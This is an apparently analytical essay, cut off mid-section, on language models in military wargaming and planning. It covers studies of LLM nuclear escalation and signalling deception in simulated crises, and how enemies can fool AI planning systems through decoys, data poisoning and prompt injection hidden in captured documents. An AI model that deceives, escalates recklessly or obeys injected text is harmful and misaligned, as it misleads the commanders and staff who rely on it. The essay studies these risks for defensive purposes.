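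The players chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Each option had a hidden value between −95 and 1,000. On each turn, the side that chose the higher-valued option generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. In one game between two copies of Claude, the first copy was 3.95 points behind on turn 5. On turn 7, it threatened the enemy's cities (value 850) while the second copy made a lesser nuclear threat (value 350). The first copy won by the full five points.

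These rules matter for the finding that no model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the menu, which began with a symbolic gesture of restraint. The models' mildest move was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7% of moves. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than capitulation, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

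A simpler explanation is the design of the game. A concession lost ground immediately unless the other side also conceded, the players could not reach a settlement, and the score did not count dead civilians. Several briefings also warned against weakness. In the alliance scenario, for instance, the leader was told that looking indecisive would set off a cascade of defections to the rival. Real leaders hear such warnings too, but they also have reasons to compromise that the game left out. The finding is therefore good evidence of how these models play this game, but much weaker evidence that they can't concede.

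### What the 95% measures

According to the paper, in 95% of games (20 of 21), both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. The share of games in which at least one side reached what Payne calls tactical nuclear use was also 95%. Other accounts of the study variously give 95% as the share of games involving nuclear threats, nuclear signalling or nuclear use.

"Tactical use" here means any move with a value of 450 or more, and that band contains some threats:

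| Value | Move | Does it attack with nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration | No |
| 175 | Move tactical nuclear weapons forward | No |
| 250 | Test or remote detonation | No, though a weapon explodes |
| 350 | Threaten the opponent's forces | No |
| 450 | Strike one military target | Yes |
| 575–725 | Strike a homeland base, or several targets | Yes |
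| 850–950 | Threaten cities, or give a last warning | No |
| 1,000 | Attack the capital and population centres | Yes |

Payne counts three strategic threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these came in three separate games and nobody used one later in those games, the share of games with a nuclear attack would drop to 17 of 21, or 81%, which would still be very high by historical standards.

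Neither figure is a share of decisions. The players made about 650 moves in total. One of the paper's tables lists 28 moves at 450 or above, excluding those made on the last turn of a game. Even if every last-turn move had also been at 450 or above, the total would be 70, or about 11% of all moves. A game counts towards the 95% if either player crosses the threshold once, and each player had about 16 turns in the average game. If each player had only a 2% chance of crossing it on any turn, at least one would still do so in nearly half of such games.

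### Deadlines, signals and deception

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. Against other models, Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of eight with a deadline. Gemini did poorly in both formats, winning one of four open-ended games and three of eight with a deadline.

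GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. The median of its most severe move per game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It reached strategic nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less severe move it had chosen. Only Gemini chose strategic nuclear war deliberately, on turn 4 of a scenario whose briefing said that the opponent was about to strike first.

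A deadline gives a losing player a good reason to gamble. Whoever held more territory when time ran out won, and nobody faced retaliation on the following turn. GPT-5.2 wrote in one such game that "there is no future turn to recover". Real governments always face later consequences, so this may have been a sensible reading of artificial rules. The games with deadlines also used particular scenarios, including a first strike and the survival of the regime. Payne accepts that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, and the number of games is small.

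The change still matters for anyone characterising an AI opponent, because an officer who had watched only the open-ended games would have described GPT-5.2 as timid. Claude made roughly this mistake on turn 11 of a 12-turn game. About one point from outright victory, it took GPT-5.2's unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve, and then lost to a threat against its cities.

Payne measures deception by the gap between a model's public signal and its action, counting the two as a match if they are within 50 points. GPT-5.2 matched its signals 75% of the time, Claude 72% and Gemini 50%. When the stakes were low, at values below 200, Claude matched 84% of the time, but between 200 and 500 it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Payne interprets this as a cunning strategy of building trust while little is at risk and exploiting it later.

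That may be right, but the measure exaggerates the pattern. The options are close together at the bottom of the scale and far apart at the top. A player could announce a formal protest (3), send troops across the border (50) and still count as honest, whereas almost any one-step difference above 200 counts as a mismatch. Accidents can also look like deliberate deception. In the paper's main example of GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation, the model signalled several nuclear strikes (725) and chose that same option. The accident rule then raised the result to 1,000, which the paper lists as the model's action.

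It is also unclear whether the signals could have deceived anyone. According to one passage in the appendix, players saw an opponent's signal only after the turn was over, together with the action. If so, a false signal could damage the sender's reputation but couldn't mislead the opponent in time. The accidents are better evidence of concealment. They affected 46 turns, and no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the models were prompted to consider doing so. However, bluffing an enemy is part of most wargames and doesn't show whether a model would mislead its own staff.

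### How wording, language and model choice move the results

Researchers have worried about escalation by language models since at least 2024. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted their answers. Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones are still sensitive to how the game is set up.

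*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at a Washington think tank and Scale AI, tested eight models on 151 short scenarios, half of them about escalation. Each escalation question had five possible answers, from no escalation to nuclear use. The researchers asked every question five times. The models recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of their answers, though they recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

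*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) uses a scenario at the other extreme, in which the model advises a nuclear-armed country against one that has no nuclear weapons and cannot retaliate. Nine earlier rounds are already fixed, and the model makes only the final move. Launching always wins, and the model is told that the leadership "expects you to WIN". The prompt includes nothing about civilians or ethics.

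GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these studies:

| Setting | What counts | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues, one multiple-choice answer | Recommends nuclear use | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, open-ended games | Reaches 450 or above at least once | 1 of 6 |
| Payne, games with a deadline | Reaches 450 or above at least once | 8 of 8 |
| Touchent, one move that guarantees victory | Launches | 93–100% of runs |

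The rows measure different things, and a whole game offers many more chances to use a weapon than a single question does. Even so, the results vary much too widely to call GPT-5.2 generally hawkish or cautious.

The language of the prompt can matter almost as much as the rules of the game. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was winning Touchent's game, it launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. When the two sides were level, switching from English to Japanese cut the rate from 93% to 17%. When Claude was losing badly, the switch made little difference (97% against 90%). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese when it was ahead, but five other models launched in most runs in either language.

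The language in which the model reasoned seems to matter more than the language of the question. Using the scenario in which Claude was already ahead, Touchent added an instruction to do all analysis in a particular language. English prompts led to launches in 93% of runs with English reasoning and 37% with Japanese reasoning. Adding the English instruction raised the rate from 40% to 93%, although it contained nothing about strategy. A staff officer who added such an instruction for convenience could therefore greatly change the opponent's behaviour.

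Changing the scenario's emphasis had a similar effect in a game about Greenland. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. In the English-language runs, 10.7% of actions were escalatory at baseline. The share rose to 28.6% when the prompt stressed possible American coercion, and was 10.9% when it stressed international law and self-determination. Escalatory actions include aggressive public statements and economic pressure, so these rates are not comparable with the nuclear ones.

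The Greenland figures deserve less weight than the others. Of the 2,572 games in the English sample, 317 appear to come from a mock program standing in for the models, and another 70 are of uncertain origin. Adl and Williams could not confirm that any of their Danish or Chinese games involved real models, so we can learn very little from their comparison of languages.

The table below puts the main effects together.

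| What changed | What it changed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Nuclear threat or use, Jensen and colleagues | 8% to 23% |
| Country that the model advises | The same | 10% to 31% |
| Added sentences about national survival and a nuclear strike | The same | 1 point lower to 8 points higher |
| English or Japanese prompt | Launches by Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a level game, Touchent | 93% or 17% |
| Stress on coercion | Escalatory actions, Adl and Williams | 10.7% to 28.6% |

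Models differ from one another across the studies, and the set-up can change what they do. The studies do not consistently show that language models are generally warlike. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation in 58% of its answers in the study by Jensen and colleagues, and models chose cooperative or other non-escalatory actions most of the time in the Greenland game.

### Personas and comparisons with people

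A useful persona has to make the model behave more like the country it represents. Naming a country clearly changes the model's behavior. In otherwise identical scenarios, Jensen and colleagues found nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when the model advised North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States, averaged over eight models. Some of this difference may reflect real doctrine, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. It may also reflect how English-language writing portrays these countries. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it can't measure how realistic the models' behavior is.

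Using a Chinese model to play China would not guarantee a realistic opponent either. Among the eight models, Baidu's ERNIE chose nuclear options least often, while GLM, from another Chinese developer, chose them most often.

Character descriptions may affect a model's behavior less than country names do. Payne made one leader cautious and image-conscious and the other unpredictable and dramatic, but reports that each model kept its own habits whichever leader it played. If so, two wargame players run by the same model may behave more alike than their descriptions suggest.

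One set of answers looks clearly unrealistic as a guide to how states behave. Jensen and colleagues asked the models whether countries with political reasons or the technical capacity to build nuclear weapons should do so. Every model advised against it at least 99% of the time. Yet nine states have nuclear weapons, and each decided at some point to acquire or keep them. The models' advice may well be good, but a red cell has to play realistic opponents, and one that always gave this advice would almost never play a government that builds the bomb, which is a case planners need to study.

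Few studies directly compare AI players with people. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), Solopova, Skorik and colleagues gave six models the same material and choices as groups of graduate students in four crisis exercises. The models picked the same action as the students 25–54% of the time in the first round and 16–33% of the time in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random guessing would have matched the students about 17–33% of the time.

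The drop in the second round is hard to interpret. The students discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, while the prompt in the paper has the models choose for both rounds at once, so the models may have lacked information that the students had. The paper also doesn't compare different groups of students, who might not have agreed with each other much more often than the models agreed with them. A finding more relevant to red cells is that the models explained their choices mainly in terms of stability and cooperation, and seldom reasoned like an adversary trying to gain at someone else's expense.

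A better test would give several teams of regional experts the same role as the AI, to see whether its play falls within the range of theirs. Replaying a historical crisis, such as the Cuban missile crisis, would be a weaker test because a language model's training data includes the outcome. Recent exercises with unpublished records would reduce that problem, but a good match would show only that the AI plays like the experts, and both could be wrong about how Beijing would act.

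### From a game to advice

Both Payne's scoring and Touchent's guaranteed victory reward escalation, so a model that escalates in these games may just be playing well. GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear line in all eight of its deadline games, but an analyst can't conclude from this that its advice would escalate a real war unless the behaviour came from the model and not mainly from the game.

The behaviour would also have to carry over from playing a leader to advising one, and some evidence suggests that it doesn't do so reliably. Touchent chose a board game format partly because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike. They answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game. GPT-5.2 hardly ever recommended nuclear use when Jensen and colleagues asked it what a state should do.

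Escalatory advice escalates a war only if a commander follows it and the enemy responds in kind. In Payne's games, opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves, but those opponents were also language models and lost territory if they chose a less escalatory option. A real government might retreat, call an ally or misunderstand the signal. Predicting a war from these games therefore depends on several weak assumptions, and the published games test only some of them.

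Calm behavior in a test is equally weak evidence that a model will stay calm in a crisis, because a crisis brings deadlines and frightening language, and staff officers will put both into their prompts. GPT-5.2 showed restraint until it faced a deadline. Payne reasonably concludes that safety tests should vary the time pressure as well as the scenario.

In ordinary planning, it may also be better to watch for smaller tendencies than for nuclear launches. A tendency to suggest a threat where a human adviser would suggest a pause would be harder to notice, but could still matter if thousands of staff officers used the same model. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that suggest nuclear threats this readily could make such threats seem more normal. Researchers could test this directly by having officers handle the same crisis with and without a model's advice and comparing their decisions,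 but none of these studies did so.

### Why a thousand runs are not a thousand opponents

One of the main attractions of AI players is that they can easily replay a game many times, but the results are easy to misread. Suppose the brigade plays its river crossing 1,000 times against one model and succeeds in 900. The usual formula gives a success rate of 90%, plus or minus about two percentage points. That margin covers only random variation between games against this model, with this prompt and these rules. If the model never attacks bridging equipment on the road, the brigade could play another million games without learning that its trucks are exposed.

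The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues shows how much uncertainty a margin of error can leave out when it is based on a single model. With a thousand independent answers from each model, the estimated rate of nuclear threats and use would be about 8% for ERNIE, give or take two points, and 23% for GLM, give or take three. A staff that had used only one of the models would have a precise estimate but no hint of the other result.

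Statisticians have a rough correction for observations that share a common cause:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of runs, and ρ is the share of the variation between possible opponents that comes from lasting habits rather than chance. If ρ is 0.1, 100 runs of one model are equivalent to about 9.2 independent opponents and 1,000 runs to about 9.9, so the extra 900 runs add less than one opponent. Nobody knows the right value of ρ for AI red cells, and the formula also relies on the generous assumption that the model is a random pick from the opponents the brigade might face.

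Repeating a run is still useful because it shows what the model tends to do and how much depends on chance. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the benchmark's escalation questions, and for 24% of the questions the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers, so a single run can be badly misleading.

Using several models helps more than adding runs, but the models are not fully independent, since they learn from much of the same text. In the exercises by Solopova and colleagues, agreement among the models was slightly higher than agreement among the models and students combined. The problem varies by topic in the benchmark. Of the 28 pairs of models, 27 gave significantly different answers on escalation, but none did on whether to build nuclear weapons, so eight models gave little more variety than one on that question. A staff would get more variety by also changing the enemy's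 goals, information and forces, and by having people write some of those changes.

### What a game can show without predicting anyone

Defenders of AI wargames can accept nearly all of this and reply that a wargame is meant to reveal options and test assumptions, not to predict the enemy. Much of the time they are right. A staff needs only one working example to show that a plan can be beaten, although it would need opponents who resemble the real one to claim that the plan fails one time in ten.

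An AI red cell can expose a weakness in a plan without resembling the enemy commander. For example, it might ignore the brigade's assault and shell the only road on which the bridging trucks can reach the river. The staff can look at the map, check the range of the enemy's guns and ask the engineers about another route. If the attack is feasible and there is no other route, the plan has a serious weakness, even if the model chose this attack in only one run out of 500. The experiment by Vidra and colleagues, in which giving the enemy more responses lowered the friendly win rate, suggests that it is worth searching widely for such attacks.

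Payne sees a similar use for AI players in strategy, where they could play thousands of crises to explore ideas about deterrence, provided that researchers first learn where the models' reasoning differs from human reasoning. The nuclear games raised at least one idea that planners can take seriously, that an opponent with a long record of restraint may be most dangerous just before a deadline. The idea merits study even if GPT-5.2 does not resemble any head of government.

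This defence has limits. A red cell that finds no weakness proves little, because it may share the planners' blind spots. One that reports 300 weaknesses may waste the night before an operation unless somebody can sort them quickly. Political assumptions also can't be checked the way the road was. A staff can measure the range of a gun, but it can't measure whether a foreign government will back down after the second threat, even if the game depends on it.

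## How an adversary can deceive a planning system

An enemy can mislead a planning system without breaking into it. If a decoy tank looks real to a drone's camera, the software behind the camera can work as designed and still produce a bad plan. Public evidence covers only separate parts of this process, such as sensors, databases and language models that receive conflicting reports. It shows that false information can badly damage a plan, but it does not settle whether software is easier to fool than a human staff.

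### From a decoy to a confident plan

In the river example, suppose that the bridge is in the north and the downstream crossing is in the south. The enemy has hidden its armoured reserve in a wood opposite the southern site, and wants the brigade to cross there. The deception could work as follows:

1. The enemy puts decoy tanks near the bridge. A drone films them, and image-recognition software labels them as a tank company.
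2. The label enters the common operational picture, the shared map on which headquarters track friendly and enemy units.
3. A model uses the map to estimate the enemy's intent, and concludes that the reserve will counterattack in the north.
4. The planning tool recommends the southern crossing, well away from the tanks.
5. A wargame starts from the same map. The simulated reserve needs 90 minutes to drive south, the leading battalions need 60 minutes to cross, and the plan succeeds in 900 of 1,000 runs.

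The real reserve is ten minutes away. The wargame couldn't show this because every run began with the tanks in the wrong place. A physics simulator wouldn't reject the plan either.

A staff that wargames on a paper map has the same problem, but software can make it worse. Winning 900 of 1,000 runs looks like strong evidence, and step 2 can remove reasons for doubt. An analyst watching the video might notice that the tanks haven't moved for two days and have left no tracks, but on the map they look the same as tanks that a scout has watched driving into position.

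### Doubt and false certainty

In *The Future of Deception in War*, Ryan and Singer (2025) distinguish deception that increases ambiguity from deception that makes a wrong answer more attractive. If the enemy showed signs of armour at four places along the river, the staff would not know which to believe, whereas the decoys at the bridge make them confident of something false.

Doubt delays the commander and may lead them to spread forces too thinly, but a well-designed system should report low confidence, and the commander can then send scouts or hold back a larger reserve. False certainty comes with no such warning, because the reports agree and confidence is high, as they would be with good intelligence. Deception maxims from a 1981 CIA research project, which the US Army later included in its doctrine, advise planners to create false certainty where they can.

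Another maxim is that strengthening an opponent's existing belief is easier than changing it. Systems that use the enemy's doctrine to fill gaps in the map, as the South Korean design does, could be vulnerable to this. The enemy knows its own doctrine, so it can guess where the model will predict units. A few decoys in those places might be enough to make the model add the rest of a battalion that doesn't exist.

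### When three reports are really one

Repetition can also create false certainty. Suppose the staff initially thinks the enemy is equally likely to be preparing its counterattack in the north or in the south. Then a radio intercept, an ally's intelligence summary and an analyst's note all point north. Taken alone, each report is four times as likely to appear if the attack is coming in the north as if it is coming in the south.

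| Where the reports came from | Odds, north to south | Probability of a northern attack |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent sources | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| One honest source, which the other two repeat | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| One source that the enemy planted regardless of the truth | 1 to 1 | 50% |

If three reports of a planned attack in the north come from independent sources, and each alone would multiply the odds of that attack by 4, together they multiply the odds by 64 (4 × 4 × 4). If two of the reports only repeat the third, they add nothing. If the enemy would have planted the same story whether it meant to attack in the north or the south, the reports do not change the odds. If it plants stories about the north only when it means to attack in the south, the reports are evidence for a southern attack.

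A system that only counts reports would calculate 98.5% in every case. A language model asked for a summary may make a similar mistake less visibly by writing that three sources agree.

The staff will rarely know that a source is a plant, but it can allow for the possibility. If an honest source names the right direction 80% of the time, and there is a 20% chance that the enemy planted this one regardless of where it will attack, the probability of a northern attack is 70%.

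More sources make deception harder if they are separate. If the enemy controls one of three channels and uses it to point north while the other two point south, a staff that trusts all three equally will put the chance of a northern attack at 20%. Ryan and Singer cite a maxim known as Jones's Lemma, after the British wartime scientist R. V. Jones, that deception gets harder as the victim gains channels of information but more believable as the deceiver gains control of them.

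### Lessons from Ukraine

Before its 2024 offensive into Russia's Kursk region, Ukraine encouraged the existing belief that it could not attack on a large scale. According to Ryan and Singer, it massed troops in the neighbouring Sumy region, ostensibly for defence. Better sensors would only have confirmed that the troops were there, because the deception concerned their purpose, which cameras cannot record.

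Russia uses decoys on a much larger scale in the air. Its strikes on Ukraine include unarmed drones that look like armed ones on radar. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, puts their price below $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs at least several hundred thousand dollars. A defender who shoots down a decoy with such a missile therefore spends far more than the attacker did. Ukraine has since developed an interceptor drone that costs about $2,500, which makes it much cheaper to shoot at everything. Decoys also distort planning. Maurin cites reports that they made up half of some swarms, so a system that took every radar track as an armed drone would count twice as many armed drones as those swarms contained.

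Maurin served in a Ukrainian command post near Pokrovsk and describes a different use of deception there in January 2025. The Ukrainians didn't know whether they still held a trench, so Maurin pretended to be in it and called for help over a radio channel that the Russians were monitoring. Two minutes later, a drone filmed two soldiers leaving a bunker to check the trench, apparently with a prisoner, which revealed that the Russians held it.

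In the same way, a planning system that reacts quickly and predictably to new reports may show an enemy which reports it has accepted. The enemy could plant a report, watch which units move, and adjust the next one. This is a reason to be careful about letting software reposition forces automatically, although Maurin fooled soldiers, not software. Maurin describes the effect on automated classifiers as proposed, not observed. Maurin also runs a company that makes decoys.

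Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* (December 2026) reports a simpler trick, in which Russian troops leave dummy weapons in plain view near real ones that are much better hidden. An analyst or a program that stops searching after finding the decoy would miss the real launcher. Russian crews have also painted vehicles in bold patterns that may hide them from Ukrainian drones. AI experts told Chapple, in *Zebra Trucks*, that any vivid pattern will not work for long, presumably because developers can train their software on pictures of it.

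### China's "counter-AI" doctrine

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) treats an opponent's AI as a target in its own right. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, a November 2025 article by Tye Graham and Peter W. Singer, summarises a series in the army's newspaper, PLA Daily. The doctrine divides the target into three parts:

- Data: false or corrupted information, and vehicles disguised to look like something else to cameras, radar and heat sensors. The opponent's picture of the battlefield becomes wrong.
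- Algorithms: inputs that exploit a model's weak spots. The model misreads what it receives or wastes time on fruitless searches.
- Computing power: physical and cyber attacks on data centres and communications, or enough electronic noise to overload them. The system slows down or stops.

PLA Daily argued that attacking all three at once is the most reliable approach. This makes sense because a staff whose system is running slowly has less time to check its data. Attacks on computing power are easy to notice, and a staff that knows its planning tool is down can go back to paper if it has kept in practice. If the data are corrupted instead, the staff may carry on as normal.

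The article's main example is an exercise at Zhurihe, a training area in the Gobi Desert. Blue Force fired on what it took to be Red Force's artillery and appeared to destroy it in waves. As Blue started moving to avoid return fire, the exercise controllers called a halt and announced that Blue had lost more than half of its fire units. Red's commander explained afterwards that the area was full of decoy guns and imitation signatures of troops and units. These decoys had drawn fire from Blue's AI-assisted targeting system, and the firing had revealed where Blue's guns were.

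Zhurihe shows how a single deception can both waste an opponent's ammunition and expose its positions. It is weaker evidence that AI made Blue easier to fool, because there was no comparison with a Blue force that chose targets without AI. The account is also second-hand and relies on the winning commander's explanation, and it makes the PLA's own side look good, since Blue usually plays the foreign enemy in Chinese exercises. The AI was choosing targets, not writing a plan, although a planner who believed Red's artillery was gone would probably have ordered an advance.

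Newspaper articles are better evidence of what Chinese officers are discussing than of what their units can do. Defense One does report some training, such as a drone regiment adding fake targets to its drills in August 2023. It also reports advice to practice deciding when to overrule AI. Chinese companies sell camouflage that works against several kinds of sensor, as well as inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts.

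In *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, an article in Taiwan's navy journal, 張 (Zhang) recommends polluting data and using decoys to undermine the AI systems the PLA uses for wargaming. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), an American essay on the Lieber Institute's military-law site, urges the United States to secretly corrupt its adversaries' training data. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated 'personalities' for decoy cellphones* that the Pentagon has asked companies for AI-generated "personalities" that would make decoy phones look like real people's, in order to fool enemy AI. Any army that relies on AI planning should therefore expect opponents to try to deceive its systems.

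### Poisoned data and hidden instructions

An enemy can fool sensors with decoys, and can also corrupt the data that an AI planning system learns from or searches, which is called data poisoning. False training data may cause the model to misjudge a whole class of cases. If the false data is in a database that the model searches, its reasoning may be sound but based on a false figure, such as how much weight a bridge can bear.

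The best evidence on poisoned databases comes from scientific research. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) gave AI agents research questions on subjects such as hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and the agents searched for data themselves. The researchers had placed an altered version of a real dataset where the agents could find it, using private repositories so that the false data would not spread.

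The agents retrieved the altered data in 84% of 450 runs. Their final write-up presented the false findings without a caveat in 49.56% of runs, and they flagged the manipulation in only 6%. The agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro was fooled most often (62%), followed by those using Claude Opus 4.7 (55%) and GPT-5.5 (31%). It made no significant difference whether the altered data contradicted the true finding or exaggerated it.

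Some agents that found both the genuine and the fake data criticised the methods behind the genuine data and accepted the fake. More critical prompts lowered the deception's success rate, apparently by changing which data the agents retrieved, but did not make the agents better at detecting false data.

An outsider can't upload files to a classified military network as easily as to a public website, but staffs also use public maps, commercial satellite pictures and data from allies. An agent that looks up bridges and rail lines does much the same job as the research agents. Gyevnár and colleagues did not test whether human scientists would have noticed the altered data, so the experiment can't show that people would have done better.

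In a prompt injection attack, an adversary hides text in material that a language model reads, and the model treats that text as an instruction. If the brigade used a model to summarise captured documents, the hidden text might make it leave an enemy unit out of the summary. An agent with access to other systems might reveal secrets or change an entry on the map. Decoys can fool both people and software, but hidden instructions work only on the model, so an officer who reads only the summary is unlikely to notice them.

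*Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) considers what could happen if allied countries trained a shared model without showing one another their data. It lists four dangers: leaked secrets, members who use the shared model but contribute nothing to it, sabotage of the model's reasoning, and false information that spreads to every member. The last is mostly ordinary data poisoning. The paper includes no experiments, so it suggests what to test but doesn't show how likely the attacks are to succeed.

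### WARBENCH: planning with missing and conflicting reports

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) is the most direct test of how bad information affects AI-written plans. In this benchmark, nine language models each wrote a course of action for each of 136 scenarios, which were based on real conflicts since 1945 with the names of countries and places removed.

Three language models scored the plans out of ten, with up to three points each for choosing targets and allocating forces, and up to two each for timing and protecting friendly troops. The researchers converted the totals to a scale from 0 to 1. Military-law experts wrote the checklists the judges used, and the majority verdict decided each legal question. The table shows decision quality in the easiest and hardest terrain, and how often each model's recommendations complied with the laws of war.

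| Model | Quality, open or desert | Quality, urban | Legal compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.91 | 0.74 | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.71 | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 82.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.83 | 0.63 | 79.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.79 | 0.59 | 75.6% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.39 | 0.16 | 35.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.36 | 0.13 | 38.5% |
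| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.33 | 0.11 | 31.0% |

The last three are small models that can run on a laptop, which a headquarters might need if it has no connection to a data centre. Compressing them to run faster made them even worse. Llama-3.2-3B's legal compliance fell from 31% to 7.5% at the strongest compression.

All nine models also did worse when one side heavily outnumbered the other. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 0.95 in roughly even fights to 0.76 when the ratio exceeded three to one.

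Most of the legal violations involved disproportionate force (38%) or attacks on protected sites such as hospitals (27%). Li and colleagues found that models which identified more of the legal constraints also complied more often, and concluded that violations came mainly from overlooking a rule rather than disregarding it. In the five models that could reason at length before answering, doing so raised compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average but decision quality by only 0.02. Models that refused more often were not necessarily more careful about the law. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios, more than twice as many as Claude Opus 4.6, but complied less often in those it answered.

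One test deleted part of each scenario, and another replaced details with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model, scored 0.84 with full information, 0.82 with 20% of the scenario missing, 0.74 with 40% missing, and 0.52 with 60% missing. When 40% of the intelligence was contradictory, its score fell to 0.48, and Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 0.17 to 0.06.

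False information did much more harm than missing information. Removing 40% of the scenario lowered the best model's score by 0.10, while contradicting 40% lowered it by 0.36. The comparison is a little rough because the researchers deleted whole sentences in one test and replaced individual details in the other.

According to Li and colleagues, the models tended to choose one version of events and ignore the reports that contradicted it. If so, deception meant to create doubt could instead make a staff that relies on a language model falsely certain. The staff would receive a confidently worded plan and might never learn that the sources disagreed. When information was missing, the models often fell back on comparing troop numbers and seldom asked for clarification.

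The study had no human comparison group, so the fall from 0.84 to 0.48 is hard to interpret. When a false report replaces a true one, even a perfect planner may be unable to work out the truth. The scoring also gives no points for asking questions or sending scouts, so a cautious officer who did both before committing any troops might have scored badly.

Three of the nine tested models, including the top scorer, also judged the results. On a sample of 27 scenarios, these judges agreed with human experts on legal questions 85–93% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of their tactical judgement. Li and colleagues placed the contradictions at random. A real deceiver would rarely control 40% of a staff's intelligence, but would choose the few reports that matter most. The benchmark could therefore overstate or understate the danger. The tests date from January and February 2026, and models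 released since then may handle conflicting reports better.

### Are people harder to fool?

Human staffs have often fallen for deception. In 1973, Egypt convinced Israel that its preparations for war were routine exercises. A planning system that an enemy can sometimes deceive may still be an improvement on human staffs, especially if it stores every report and compares data from many sensors at once.

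In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation study, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues examined attempts to hide objects and signals from military AI. They judged specially designed attacks less dangerous than academic papers suggest, because the attacker needs to know a lot about the system and simpler methods often work better. In one test, software identified speakers from voice recordings 82% of the time. An AI-designed attack cut that to 70%, while crudely degrading the sound cut it to 32%.

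Zhang and colleagues also found that combining different sensors should help, since a pattern that confuses a camera has no effect on radar. Suppose a decoy has a 20% chance of fooling each of three sensors. If the sensors fail independently, it will fool at least two only about 10% of the time. If a decoy that fools one sensor always fools the others, the chance of fooling at least two is 20%.

Sensors can fail together. In 2018, an Uber test car with cameras, radar and laser sensors killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In the last 5.6 seconds, its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times and discarded the record of her movement each time. Nobody was trying to deceive the car, but the case shows that a simple vote among sensors is not enough. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a system track each object over time, even when its classification changes. Their study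 is several years old and left decoys for later work.

Combining sensors therefore probably makes AI harder to fool about whether a tank exists. It helps much less in judging what the tank's commander intends, as at Kursk. A trick that works on one copy of a model may work on every other copy. But a single software update can correct them all, while officers each have to learn the lesson themselves.

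None of these studies tested the same deception on both an AI-assisted staff and an unaided one. Until a study does, it is reasonable to assume that both are vulnerable and to have each independently check the other's evidence.

### What technical defences can do

The simplest defence is to record where each item of data came from. A symbol on the map should carry its original source, its age and whether anyone observed the unit or a model estimated it. The system could then detect that three reports share one source and reduce its confidence in a northern attack from 98.5% to 80%. It could not reduce it to 50%, because a record of the source doesn't show that the enemy planted the information.

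Checking the data before use can help a great deal. When Gyevnár and colleagues told their agents in a second experiment to behave like rigorous scientists, the agents still reported the false findings without a caveat in 16.67% of runs. This fell to zero when the agents also had to run five checks on the data's origin and plausibility. But they flagged the manipulation in only 77% of runs and still used the altered data in 40%. The most effective warning signs were disagreement with related datasets and simple statistical oddities, which a more careful enemy would try to avoid.

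Strict checks can also reject true reports. Ryan and Singer list the maxim that genuine leaks often happen in improbable circumstances. A filter that discards every surprising report would make the brigade harder to deceive, but the brigade would also be easier to surprise because it would miss the reports that were true.

Checks on the data's origin cannot detect physical decoys. If a drone films a decoy tank by a bridge, the footage is authentic and unaltered. To expose the decoy, the staff needs other evidence, such as a scout's report from the ground or a record of whether the tank ever moves or uses fuel.

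Designers can reduce the harm from prompt injection by limiting what a deceived model can do. A model that reads captured documents doesn't need permission to change the map or send messages. It could still write a misleading summary, so someone should check important summaries against the originals. Lee and colleagues propose having some models attack the system while others defend it, with military experts reviewing the results, but they haven't tested the idea.

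The wargame can become a defence too, if it doesn't always start from the same picture. Suppose the brigade runs both of its plans against both possible enemy positions and gets these invented success rates:

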